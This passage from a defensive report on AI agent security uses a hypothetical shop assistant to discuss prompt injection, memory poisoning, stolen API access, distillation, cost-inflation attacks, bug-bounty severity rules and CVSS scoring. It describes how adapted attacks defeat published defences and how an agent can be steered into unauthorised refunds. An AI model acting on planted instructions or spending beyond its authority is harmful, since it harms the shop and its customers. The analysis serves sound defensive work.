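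Another difficulty is that some wrong outputs can't be fixed with a patch. Microsoft could close the EchoLeak route with a change on its servers, but the developer of a model that gives too much weight to a flattering sentence has to train it to resist, which takes longer and only makes failure less likely. The boundary between an attack and ordinary persuasion is also vague. Counting every attempt to influence an answer as an attack would include most marketing. Microsoft's severity table classes output that an attacker has merely influenced as a "content-related issue".

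The opposing argument starts from the harm to the person who relied on the output. A conference organiser who uses a review to choose papers is entitled to assume that the authors didn't dictate it. If places are limited, an author who gains one through a hidden instruction takes it from someone else. In the same way, a surveyor bribed by the seller harms a house buyer without breaking into anything, because the buyer, though free to decide, relies on the surveyor's report.

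The problem of unlimited harm is real but not unique to steered content. In the same severity table, Microsoft rates a poisoned model as critical if its decisions affect other users, and low if they affect only the attacker. Microsoft could also grade a steered answer by how it is used. The point about training is also only partly right, because some defenses are changes to ordinary software. An assistant's developer can stop a link from writing to memory without the user's consent. A conference can compare the text that software extracts from a paper with the text visible in an image of the page, as Lin suggests.

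Concealment helps distinguish security failures from other wrong outputs. When a company praises itself on its own website, readers can recognize the advertising and judge it, but they lose that chance when the company hides an instruction to the model behind a summary button. If someone then relies on the answer for a decision and the company profits, the deception is harmful for the same reasons fraud is. A security team is also better equipped than a model trainer to trace the source and warn other users. Leaving the problem to model developers is easier to justify when the influence was open or nobody relied on the answer.

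### Three questions for the support assistant

When the assistant gives a wrong answer, the shop can ask who relied on it, what they used it for, and who outside the shop could have influenced it.

| Output | Who relied on it, and for what | Which outsider could influence it | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false address for returns | A customer, to post a kettle | The supplier of the parcel-tracking tool | As a possible attack |
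| A summary stating that a grinder came back | The refund agent, to pay $180 | The customer who wrote the e-mail | As a possible attack |
| A recommendation for a poor descaler | A customer, to choose a product | The maker, through its product page | As a possible attack with a small loss per customer |
| Wrong opening hours | A customer, to plan a visit | Nobody, if the model saw only the shop's own text | As an ordinary error |
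| A rude poem that a customer requested | Nobody | The same customer | As an embarrassment at most |

The shop can fill in the third column before anything goes wrong by listing every source the harness loads and who can write to it. To trace the false returns address, an employee would then rerun the ticket several times with and without the tracking tool's description. If the address appears only when the description is present, the shop should disconnect the tool and warn everyone who got that address from the assistant.

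## Can a system's computing budget and abilities be taken or used up?

Rerunning a ticket to trace a false address costs the shop money because model providers usually charge for every token a model reads or writes. If one run of the support assistant, from the customer's e-mail to the reply, costs $0.10, a normal day's 500 messages cost $50. The shop pays for every run, no matter who caused it.

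An outsider who gets hold of the shop's access to the model gets free computing and the use of all the model's abilities, including ones unrelated to refunds, such as writing software. His requests also go through the shop's account, so the provider may close the account if he does something it forbids.

### Stolen access and who buys it

The mildest way to steal a system's computing budget requires no password. Google researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) say that people persuade customer-service chatbots to do unrelated work, such as writing code. A shop whose chatbot solved a stranger's programming problem would lose a few cents.

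Losing the key that the harness uses to call the model is much worse. The thief can send requests straight to the provider, so the refund policy, the e-mail queue and the harness's limits no longer matter. This is called LLMjacking, after the abbreviation for "large language model". The security company Sysdig claims to have coined the word in May 2024, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*

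Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on incidents handled this year by Mandiant, its incident-response business. In a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, Google reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. It also reports that, before cutting off the access, some organisations had been charged as much as $1 million, enough to run the support assistant for about 55 years at $50 a day.

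Most of these thieves steal access so that it can be resold. Google found that one group typically breaks in and another resells the access. One reseller, Jet Night, offers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Someone supplying it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly $1 million, or roughly $2 a call. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes another marketplace that charges 40 to 60 per cent below the normal price, and LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, mentions discounts of up to 97 per cent. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks an account.

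Companies that don't use AI models are also at risk. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from May 2026 that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. The attacker had a key to a company's cloud account, but the account didn't have access to the AI models at first. The attacker raised their own permissions, completed the provider's access requirements and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service began to slow them down. Many of the requests appeared to come from a reseller's customers.

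A spike like that is easy to see on a usage chart. A Sysdig strategist told IT Brew that a thief who uses little may go unnoticed for longer. Google also found a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts.

### Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued one group of resellers, ten unidentified people, in a federal court in Virginia. It had discovered in late July that outsiders were using its customers' keys for the Azure OpenAI service to produce illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Masada's *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* explains that the group had collected keys that customers had exposed on public websites. A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the operation depended on.

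In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes three groups within the network, which it calls Storm-2139. Creators built tools to bypass the safety measures on AI services, providers adapted and sold the tools, and users generated content, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

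Microsoft's announcement contains no estimate of the money lost, and the harm wasn't only financial. The buyers made images that the service would normally refuse to produce, using the accounts of companies whose only mistake was leaving a key where strangers could find it. A spending limit would have reduced those companies' bills, but the buyers could still have made many images on a small budget.

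### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who pays for every request can still take an ability that the owner didn't mean to sell. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher):

1. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>N</sub>*.
2. He stores the answers, *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y<sub>N</sub>*.
3. He adjusts the student's parameters *θ* to make those answers as likely as possible, by maximising Σ log *p<sub>θ</sub>*(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x<sub>i</sub>*).

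Here *p<sub>θ</sub>*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student answers prompt *x* with *y*. The developer doesn't need the teacher's parameters. The student mostly learns what the prompts cover, so a developer who wants a good programming model asks the teacher about programming.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese competitors of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It calls distillation itself a legitimate method, which AI companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models.

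| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what each company gained. DeepSeek accounts for about 1 per cent of them, but some of its prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives a model in training more to learn from than the answer alone. Other prompts had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use the grades to train a model by trial and error. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

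Limiting how fast each account can send requests does little to stop this copying. OWASP's *Input threats* describes an attack that needs 10,000 interactions, which takes about a week at one per minute. At that rate, 16 million exchanges would take one account 30 years, but 24,000 accounts splitting them equally would finish in about 11 hours. The provider therefore has to notice that the accounts belong together. Anthropic looks for signs such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing, but resellers make this harder by mixing the copying with other customers' requests. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

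Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It also competes with all three and uses the findings to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. The exchange counts are therefore better evidence that large-scale copying took place than of how much it improved the other models.

It is also debatable whether this was a security breach. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) describes the alleged copying as a violation of Anthropic's terms of service, and arguably it was nothing more. Nobody broke into a server or copied a file of parameters. Claude answered questions, which is the service Anthropic sells, and each exchange may have looked proper on its own. On this view, the accused companies were customers who used the service in a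 way its terms prohibited.

The false accounts weaken that comparison. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used deception to get around this restriction. That crosses a boundary Anthropic was entitled to rely on, as a visitor does by entering a building with someone else's pass. A customer who used his real name, had permission to use the service and then trained a model on the answers would only have broken a promise. The ability lost could be the same in both cases, so the size of the loss doesn't determine whether the copying was an attack. OWASP takes a broader view and lists copying a model through its answers, which it calls model exfiltration, as a security threat.

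### Making one run do the work of forty

An attacker can also waste the owner's computing power without taking any for himself. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's survey lists floods of prompts, very long contexts, expensive tool loops and "denial-of-wallet" attacks among the threats to availability. Denial-of-wallet attacks aim to make a service unaffordable rather than crash it.

One way to use up a system's computing budget is to make its model reason at length before it answers. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, and the owner normally pays for those tokens too. If a customer's e-mail contains a long puzzle or several conflicting conditions, the model may write thousands of extra tokens before it replies. The reply can still be correct, so an employee who reads only the reply will see nothing wrong.

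Agents are exposed in a second way, because they can repeat tool calls. Suppose each order record that the assistant opens refers it to another record. Every lookup is harmless, but the harness sends the model the whole context again at each step, so later steps cost more than earlier ones. If the context starts with *L* tokens and grows by *a* tokens per step, the model reads *L* tokens at the first step, *L* + *a* at the second, and so on. Over *n* steps it reads

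*T*(*n*) = *nL* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With *L* = 4,500 and *a* = 1,000, ten times as many steps means forty times as many tokens. The table assumes that cost is proportional to the tokens read and that each step takes three seconds.

| | Normal run | Inflated run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4 | 40 |
| Tokens read | 24,000 | 960,000 |
| Time | 12 seconds | 2 minutes |
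| Cost per run | $0.10 | $4 |
| Cost of 500 runs | $50 | $2,000 |

The real increase would be smaller if the provider charged less for cached text or the harness shortened old tool results. The delay also matters, because an assistant that handles one message at a time would take 16 hours and 40 minutes to get through a day's queue instead of 1 hour and 40 minutes.

The $2,000 is small next to the $100,000 the assistant could pay out in refunds, but this attack doesn't require the model to break any rule. The attacker usually gains nothing directly, so the likely culprits are people who want to hurt the shop. CrowdStrike calls deliberately running up a victim's AI bill "cost harvesting". According to Shivam, it was the most common technique CrowdStrike saw over the past year in the "impact" category of MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Those attackers had already gained access to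 the victim's AI services, so the finding doesn't show how often strangers do it by e-mail.

A budget caps the shop's bill, but the shop has to choose carefully what the budget covers. If a single limit of $100 a day covers the whole assistant, an attacker can use it up with 25 inflated tickets, leaving every other customer without service until the next day.

A limit on each ticket works better. OWASP recommends capping tool calls for each agent and each session. In this example, if the harness stopped every ticket after ten steps, the model would read at most 90,000 tokens per ticket, costing about $0.38. Even if all 500 tickets reached the cap, the day would cost $187.50. In Zhang's Agent libOS, the budget check is only one of several conditions an operation must meet, so an assistant with $90 left would still need permission to issue a refund.

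### Using up the reviewer

Some legitimate tickets will need more than ten steps, and an employee has to finish those. She also confirms every refund above $50. Her time is part of the system's capacity, and the shop can't buy more of it within minutes, as it can with computing.

Suppose she normally receives 40 refund requests a day and spends three minutes on each, which takes two hours. An attacker then sends 200 plausible claims for damaged goods, and the assistant correctly passes them all to her. At her usual pace, the 240 requests would take 12 hours. If she still has only two hours, she can leave 200 requests waiting, which makes honest customers wait for their money, or spend 30 seconds on each of the 240. If she rushes, she may approve a false claim that she would have caught in three minutes, even if the harness shows her the real tool call and the right records.

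The attacker doesn't have to deceive the model, and none of his claims needs to look suspicious. He may not care whether she approves most of them, as long as they hide the few he wants paid.

Protections that send doubtful actions to a person can add to this load. When Zhu and Wang tested their gateway with language models proposing the actions, it completed no unsafe action. Its rate of accepted unsafe requests was still 9 to 27 per cent, though all of these were drafts that hadn't been carried out. Drafts are a much better result than an unauthorised export, but in a working system someone would have to read and reject them. A stricter version of the gateway eliminated the drafts but substantially reduced useful work.

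Zhu and Wang treat creating a draft as a use of authority, and so limit how many drafts an agent can create. The shop could, for example, allow each verified customer only two waiting refund requests at a time. The limit has to apply to requests rather than approvals, because rejecting a claim takes the employee as much time as accepting one.

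## How do vendors decide whether an attack had a security impact?

The shop can measure an attack by what it lost. But when an outside researcher reports a flaw in an AI product, the vendor must decide whether the flaw is a security vulnerability, how urgently to fix it and whether to pay for the report. Many companies run bug bounties, which reward such reports, and publish rules on what qualifies. Microsoft and Google have published detailed rules for AI products, and both look mainly at what an attack does to someone other than the attacker.

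### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft introduced its severity classification for AI systems in 2023 and has revised it several times. These are the rows in the June 2026 version that go beyond training data:

| Vulnerability | What the attacker achieves | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Takes another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no click by the user | Critical |
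| Prompt injection | The same, but the user has to click at least once | Important |
| Prompt injection | Only influences the output | Assessed separately, as a content-related issue |
| Input perturbation (altering valid input so that the model gets it wrong) | The same three outcomes | The same three grades |
| Model theft | Infers or extracts the model's design or parameters | Critical if they are confidential, Low if they are public |
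| Input extraction | Recovers what another user typed | Important if it is confidential, otherwise Low |
| System prompt extraction | Recovers the developer's instructions | Not a vulnerability |

Vendors grade a prompt injection by its result and by the victim's part in it. They don't consider how persuasive the planted text was or how many of the model's rules it broke.

Microsoft still defines prompt injection as injecting instructions, which fits some attacks badly. In its 2023 announcement, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, the company wrote that injecting irrelevant information is not a vulnerability, while a command that makes the model perform a completely different task is one. The false note about the coffee grinder falls between these because it misinformed the assistant without changing its task. Input perturbation describes the note better,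 but the label wouldn't change the severity because Microsoft grades both types the same way.

Since the 2024 version, Microsoft has removed the table's rows on poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model or its data during training. It has added eleven categories of harmful content, from hate speech to election misinformation, which it marks as in or out of scope without grading them. It previously marked system prompt extraction as out of scope and now says explicitly that it is not a vulnerability.

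Microsoft might still accept a report about poisoning despite the missing rows, because it reserves the right to classify problems that the table doesn't cover. In 2023 it also explained that its general rules already covered some attacks on AI systems. For example, changing a model's stored parameters counts as tampering, and making a model respond slowly counts as denial of service.

An older change matters more for outputs. The 2023 announcement set a higher severity for manipulated responses that were shown to other users or used for decisions that affected them. By 2024, attacks that only influenced the output counted as content-related issues, regardless of who read the output.

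### Google's eight categories

Google used to handle AI flaws within a wider programme for product abuse. In October 2025 it gave them their own programme, with a single set of rules and rewards (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists the programme's eight categories as S1, S2 and A1 to A6, where the letters apparently stand for security and abuse. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a security vulnerability is a loophole that needs fixing, while an abuse risk often comes with a useful feature, so the company has to limit the misuse and keep the feature.

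| Category | What the attacker does | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks a victim's sensitive information without approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting web code that other users see on a Google-branded page, with no warning that a user wrote it | $5,000 |
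| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Persistently manipulates a victim's AI environment, without much action by the victim | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Takes data from resources that should be out of reach | Under $5,000 |
| Unauthorised product use | Turns on server features without permission | Under $5,000 |
| Denial of service | Persistently makes a service unavailable | Under $5,000 |

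The two highest figures come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and the $5,000 limits come from Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. The smallest reward is $500, according to Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*. The top rewards apply to flagship products such as Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. A rogue action in a standard product such as AI Studio earns at most $15,000. Bonuses for a novel or well-written report can raise a payment to $30,000.

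Google therefore pays up to four times as much for misuse of an agent's permissions as for a lasting change to what the agent reads. It also pays four times as much for a rogue action as for a stolen model. Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model as Critical, the same grade it gives a rogue action that requires no click. A bounty is a price for reports, not an estimate of damage, so Google's $5,000 bounty for a stolen model doesn't mean that it values its models less than Microsoft does.

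The two companies have also defined model theft differently. Microsoft's example is an attacker who builds a functionally equivalent copy using only the model's answers. In its earlier criteria, Google (2023) accepted a report only if the attacker had extracted the exact design or parameters of a confidential model. The copying of Claude that Anthropic alleges would not have met Google's criteria, because distillation doesn't extract the original model's parameters. It might meet Microsoft's definition if the copy was functionally equivalent.

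Google changed its bounties again in 2026, but the changes described in ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) concerned Android and Chrome. AI tools had produced a surge of reports, many about flaws that nobody could exploit in practice, and Google responded by tying rewards more closely to real-world impact. Chrome's programme had added reward categories for AI features the year before, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

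### Why jailbreaks don't earn a reward

Google's AI programme classifies flaws by their results, so whether it covers prompt injection depends on what the injection does. Making Gemini insult the researcher is a content issue, but using the same method to delete a stranger's files is a rogue action. News reports that put prompt injection in a single category are therefore only partly right. SecurityWeek lists it among the exclusions, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, while TechRadar lists it among the flaws that Google pays for.

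Google has given several reasons for excluding jailbreaks. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes passages saying that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and may be impossible to prevent completely. Kotsovinos and Flynn add that fixing unsafe content means training the whole model further, and for that Google's safety teams need to know which model version was running and what the user was doing. Unlike a bounty report, the feedback button inside each product records these details automatically.

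The argument about a user's own session holds for a chatbot that only produces text. If a customer gets the support assistant to write a rude poem, he is the only person who sees it. But an agent may act in one person's session with another person's permissions. The grinder customer also wrote only in his own ticket, but the assistant refunded him with the shop's money. A vendor that excluded every attack on the attacker's own session would exclude that refund too, so the rule has to depend on whom the attack affects.

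The argument that jailbreaks can't be fully prevented is weaker, because it also applies to prompt injection. Vendors accept reports of injections that cause real harm because they can usually change something other than the model, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

### What other vendors accept

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, collected up to August 2025. They found no channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 36 per cent of the vendors, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks explicitly. The table shows how many policies accepted or excluded each type of problem.

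| Problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |
| Consumption of resources | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are small, and a vendor that doesn't mention a problem may still accept a report about it. But the order is similar to the one in Microsoft's and Google's rules. Vendors reliably accept failures they would recognise in ordinary software. They disagree most about outputs, and hardly any mention computing budgets.

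When vendors explained an exclusion, they most often said that the problem had no demonstrable impact. The next most common reason was that the model was behaving as expected. OpenAI excluded some problems because they "cannot be fixed directly". Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that it seeks reports on safety concerns in Claude, and it has run a separate bounty for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safety rules on many subjects.

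Vendors can also reject the same report for different reasons. PromptRiskDB, an online collection of AI threats, describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. Among other things, an intruder could alter a user's conversation history to cover his tracks. Anthropic closed the report because the attack was local, meaning the intruder already had access to the victim's computer. Microsoft replied that the attack didn't bypass a security boundary. OpenAI thought Microsoft should fix it.

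0DIN, a bounty programme for generative AI, has a severity scheme specifically for agents. It rates attacks by what the attacker can read, change or run, and raises the severity if the victim doesn't have to do anything. For instance, tampering with a configuration in a way that affects security is medium severity, while a temporary change to private data is low. 0DIN pays nothing for an attack in which the victim must paste the attacker's prompt into their own agent.

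Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with public reports in the AI Incident Database. Most of the incidents concerned unsafe content, which vendors exclude more often than any other type of problem. Journalists and users submit these reports, so the database probably overrepresents harms that are easy to see, such as offensive answers, compared with harms like unauthorised refunds. Even so, a vendor that sends content problems to a feedback button can't assume that they are rare.

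### Three attacks on the support assistant

Suppose Microsoft or Google had built the support assistant and a researcher reported three attacks on it. The first is the grinder refund. The second is the customer's false note in the memory file about how the returns desk confirms returns. In the third, the shop's owner asks for a summary of several suppliers' offers, and a hidden instruction in one supplier's brochure makes the summary favour that supplier. Neither company has graded these cases, but their published rules suggest the following results.

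| Attack | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested refund | Critical, or Important if an employee has to click "approve" | Rogue action, up to $20,000 |
| Poisoned memory entry | Unclear until it leads to a theft or a privileged action | Context manipulation, up to $5,000 |
| Biased summary | Content-related issue, with no severity grade | Content issue, no reward |

Both companies would count the refund as a security impact because the assistant used the shop's authority for an outsider. They would treat the approval step differently. Microsoft lowers the severity rating if the victim has to click, so requiring approval for refunds above $50 would turn a Critical flaw into an Important one. The lower rating is reasonable only if the employee sees the real tool call.

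The schemes differ most on the memory entry. Google pays for lasting manipulation of the victim's AI environment, so a researcher only has to show that the note was saved and persists. Microsoft has no row for memory, so an assessor could call the saved note a privileged action and grade it Critical, or decide that so far it has only influenced the model. If the researcher waits for a later ticket and shows that the note causes a refund, both companies should give the attack their highest grade, because Google's panel pays the largest reward that any category allows.

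Neither company would treat the biased summary as a vulnerability. Microsoft's "information integrity" content category covers material intended to manipulate public understanding, and this summary had one reader. A manipulated summary can count as a vulnerability if it does more than persuade. In March 2026 Microsoft assigned a vulnerability number to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in files or e-mails manipulate its summaries. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026), an attacker could use the flaw to disclose information and to make phishing more convincing.

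### What a CVSS score measures

That Copilot flaw has a score of 7.1 out of 10 in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which most of the software industry uses to compare flaws. In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight questions. Four concern how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to take part. Three concern the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each graded none, low or high. The last is whether the damage spreads beyond the component that contains the flaw. If it doesn't, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

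Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

Each letter stands for the fixed number assigned to the assessor's answer. The Copilot flaw causes a high loss of confidentiality (*C* = 0.56), a low loss of integrity (*I* = 0.22) and no loss of availability (*A* = 0), which gives an impact of 4.22. The attack works over a network (0.85), has low complexity (0.77) and needs no privileges (0.85), but a user has to take part (0.62). Exploitability is therefore 2.84, and the total of 7.05 rounds up to 7.1.

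If no user had to take part, the score would be 8.2. If the damage also spread beyond the component, it would be 9.3, the score Microsoft gave EchoLeak. CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists another Copilot flaw with that score. A flaw that lets an attacker run code can score higher. Action1's *CVE-2026-25592* gives 10.0 to one such flaw in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's kit for building agents. That flaw could give an attacker full control of the host machine.

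The support assistant's scores depend on how the assessor interprets integrity.

| Attack | Assessor's judgement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested refund | High loss of integrity | 7.5 |
| Unrequested refund | Low loss of integrity | 5.3 |
| Biased summary, which the owner has to request | Low loss of integrity | 4.3 |
| Biased summary, which the owner has to request | No loss, because no stored record changed | 0 |

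CVSS has no field for an amount of money either. Raising the refund limit from $200 to $20,000 would leave the score unchanged unless the assessor changed the integrity rating from low to high. Optional adjustments let an organisation give integrity more weight in its own systems.

### A model that obeys one e-mail in fifty

CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, not how likely an attack is to succeed. This matters little for most software, because an exploit that works once will usually work again under the same conditions. But a language model may follow a planted instruction on one attempt and not on the next.

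CVSS has no metric for an attack's success rate. The closest is attack complexity, which is low if the attacker can expect repeatable success and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. Suppose the assistant grants a refund for 2 per cent of e-mails containing a false note. Success with a single e-mail is mostly luck, so complexity looks high and the refund, rated as a low loss of integrity, scores 3.7. But if the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 e-mails has an 87 per cent chance of at least one refund (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>). Success is then close to repeatable, so complexity looks low and the score is 5.3. Version 4.0 of CVSS, released in 2023, adds a metric for the conditions an attack requires, but still has none for success rate.

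A low success rate can also lead a vendor to reject a report. Piao and colleagues found five policies, including Meta's, that excluded problems because they were hard to reproduce. If an employee tries the 2 per cent attack ten times, there is an 82 per cent chance that it fails every time. The vendor may then close the report, even though an attacker who kept trying could exploit the flaw the same day. Reports on unreliable models can still be useful. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* counted more than 140 reports on generative AI in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, close to the rate for Google's other products.

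OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System project tries to adapt CVSS to agents. Its 2025 draft combines a CVSS score with a rating of features that can make a flaw worse, such as autonomy, access to tools, persistent memory and unpredictable behaviour. An assessor can record that the support assistant spends money by itself and remembers what customers write, neither of which CVSS covers. But the rating for unpredictability is a judgement about the agent as a whole, whereas the 2 per cent measures one attack.

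The draft contains worked examples but no validation, which would require evidence that independent assessors give the same flaw similar scores and that flaws with higher scores cause greater losses. Meanwhile, a researcher who reports the refund attack can include the number of successes with the score, such as 12 refunds from 600 e-mails, and name the model version, since an update could change the success rate.

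## Which protections fit which asset, and how well do they work?

Suppose a model update cuts the success rate of the refund attack from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The model may have become harder to mislead, or it may only have learned to recognise the wording the researcher used. An attacker will try other wordings, but a limit in the harness applies whatever the wording.

### The limits of training and filtering

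*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on 12 published defences, most of them designed to stop prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence.

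| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96 to 100% |
| Filters that look for attacks | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Hidden tests that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | One failed in every case; the other failed in 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

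In AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office and banking tasks, the fixed attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time against MetaSecAlign, one of the trained models, and adapted attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues similarly got past each of the eight defences they tried more than half the time.

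For these figures, Nasr and colleagues assumed a determined attacker with a large computing budget who could learn from each failure, sometimes by seeing how confident a filter was. Someone who e-mails the support assistant gets less feedback because he sees only the reply and whether the money arrives, but he doesn't need special software. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. In the scenarios where they compared people with an automated search, the people collectively beat the defence every time, while the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

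Newer models do much better against fixed attacks. In the tests described earlier, injected instructions worked on GPT-5.2 in 0.2 per cent of attempts, and poisoned tool descriptions worked on Claude Fable 5 in 0.4 per cent. It is harder to say how these models would do against an attacker who keeps adapting. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an attacking model sees the defender's earlier replies and changes its approach. On the attacker's first turn alone, the success rate was 0 to 1 per cent. A test that stopped there would therefore suggest a nearly perfect defence without measuring how often later attempts succeed.

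Filters are still worth having. Nasr and colleagues recommend them as one layer because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks, which make up most of the injections on the public web. But the shop can't use a filter's detection rate to work out the most it could lose.

### Which abilities an agent may combine

A simple way to limit the damage is to avoid giving one agent every ability an attacker needs. Software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, process untrusted content and communicate externally. McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that this combination exposes the agent to data theft through indirect prompt injection. If any of the three is missing, an attacker can't use injected text to make the agent send them private data.

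Meta has proposed a broader rule. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which reprints the wording, says that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes state or communicates externally.

The rule is meant to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

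The two rules give different answers for some versions of the support assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read e-mails and orders and issue refunds, while an employee sends all replies | Avoided | Broken | A refund for a grinder the customer kept |
| Read outside text and send replies, with no access to orders or refunds | Avoided | Satisfied | A reply with a false address for returns |
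| Read e-mails and orders and write drafts for an employee | Avoided | Satisfied | A draft that persuades the employee to pay |
| Read only the returns desk's records and issue refunds | Avoided | Satisfied | Mistaken refunds that no outsider caused |

The first row shows the trifecta's main weakness as a test, which is that it addresses only data theft. The grinder customer took money but received no data he wasn't entitled to. Meta's rule covers this case because issuing a refund changes state.

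The other three rows satisfy both rules but can still go wrong. For example, a customer who posts her kettle to a false address loses it even if the assistant had no access to anything sensitive. The diagram that Conffab reprints labels every pair of properties "Safe", which overstates the protection, since the rule is meant to prevent only the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection.

Applying the rule to each session separately leaves another gap. The assistant could read a customer's e-mail in one session, save a false note to its memory file, and issue refunds in a later session that contains no e-mail. The shop should count the memory file as an untrustworthy input, because otherwise the later session would satisfy the rule.

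Many useful agents need all three properties. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an e-mail assistant that reads new messages from anyone, looks through the existing inbox and sends replies. The support assistant also needs all three, so under the rule a person would have to approve its refunds. The shop's employee already spends two hours a day on 40 refunds above $50. If there were another 60 smaller ones a day, approving all 100 at three minutes each would take her five hours.

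### Permission for one refund at a time

The shop could instead let the assistant keep all three properties but give it the power to pay only when a particular refund is due. Hardy's capability token suits this because it names one object and carries the right to use it. In Agent libOS, Zhang adapts the token for agents by recording who issued it, who holds it, what the holder may do and under what constraints. The token can also have an expiry date and a maximum number of uses. An agent that passes a token to another agent can narrow the rights but never widen them.

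When the returns desk confirms that a $60 kettle has come back, the shop's software could issue a token that is valid for ten minutes and allows one refund of up to $60 on order 4417, to the card used for the purchase. The assistant's account would have no general right to issue refunds. In the grinder case, the returns desk has not confirmed a return, so the software never issues a token and the refund call fails, however convincing the e-mail is.

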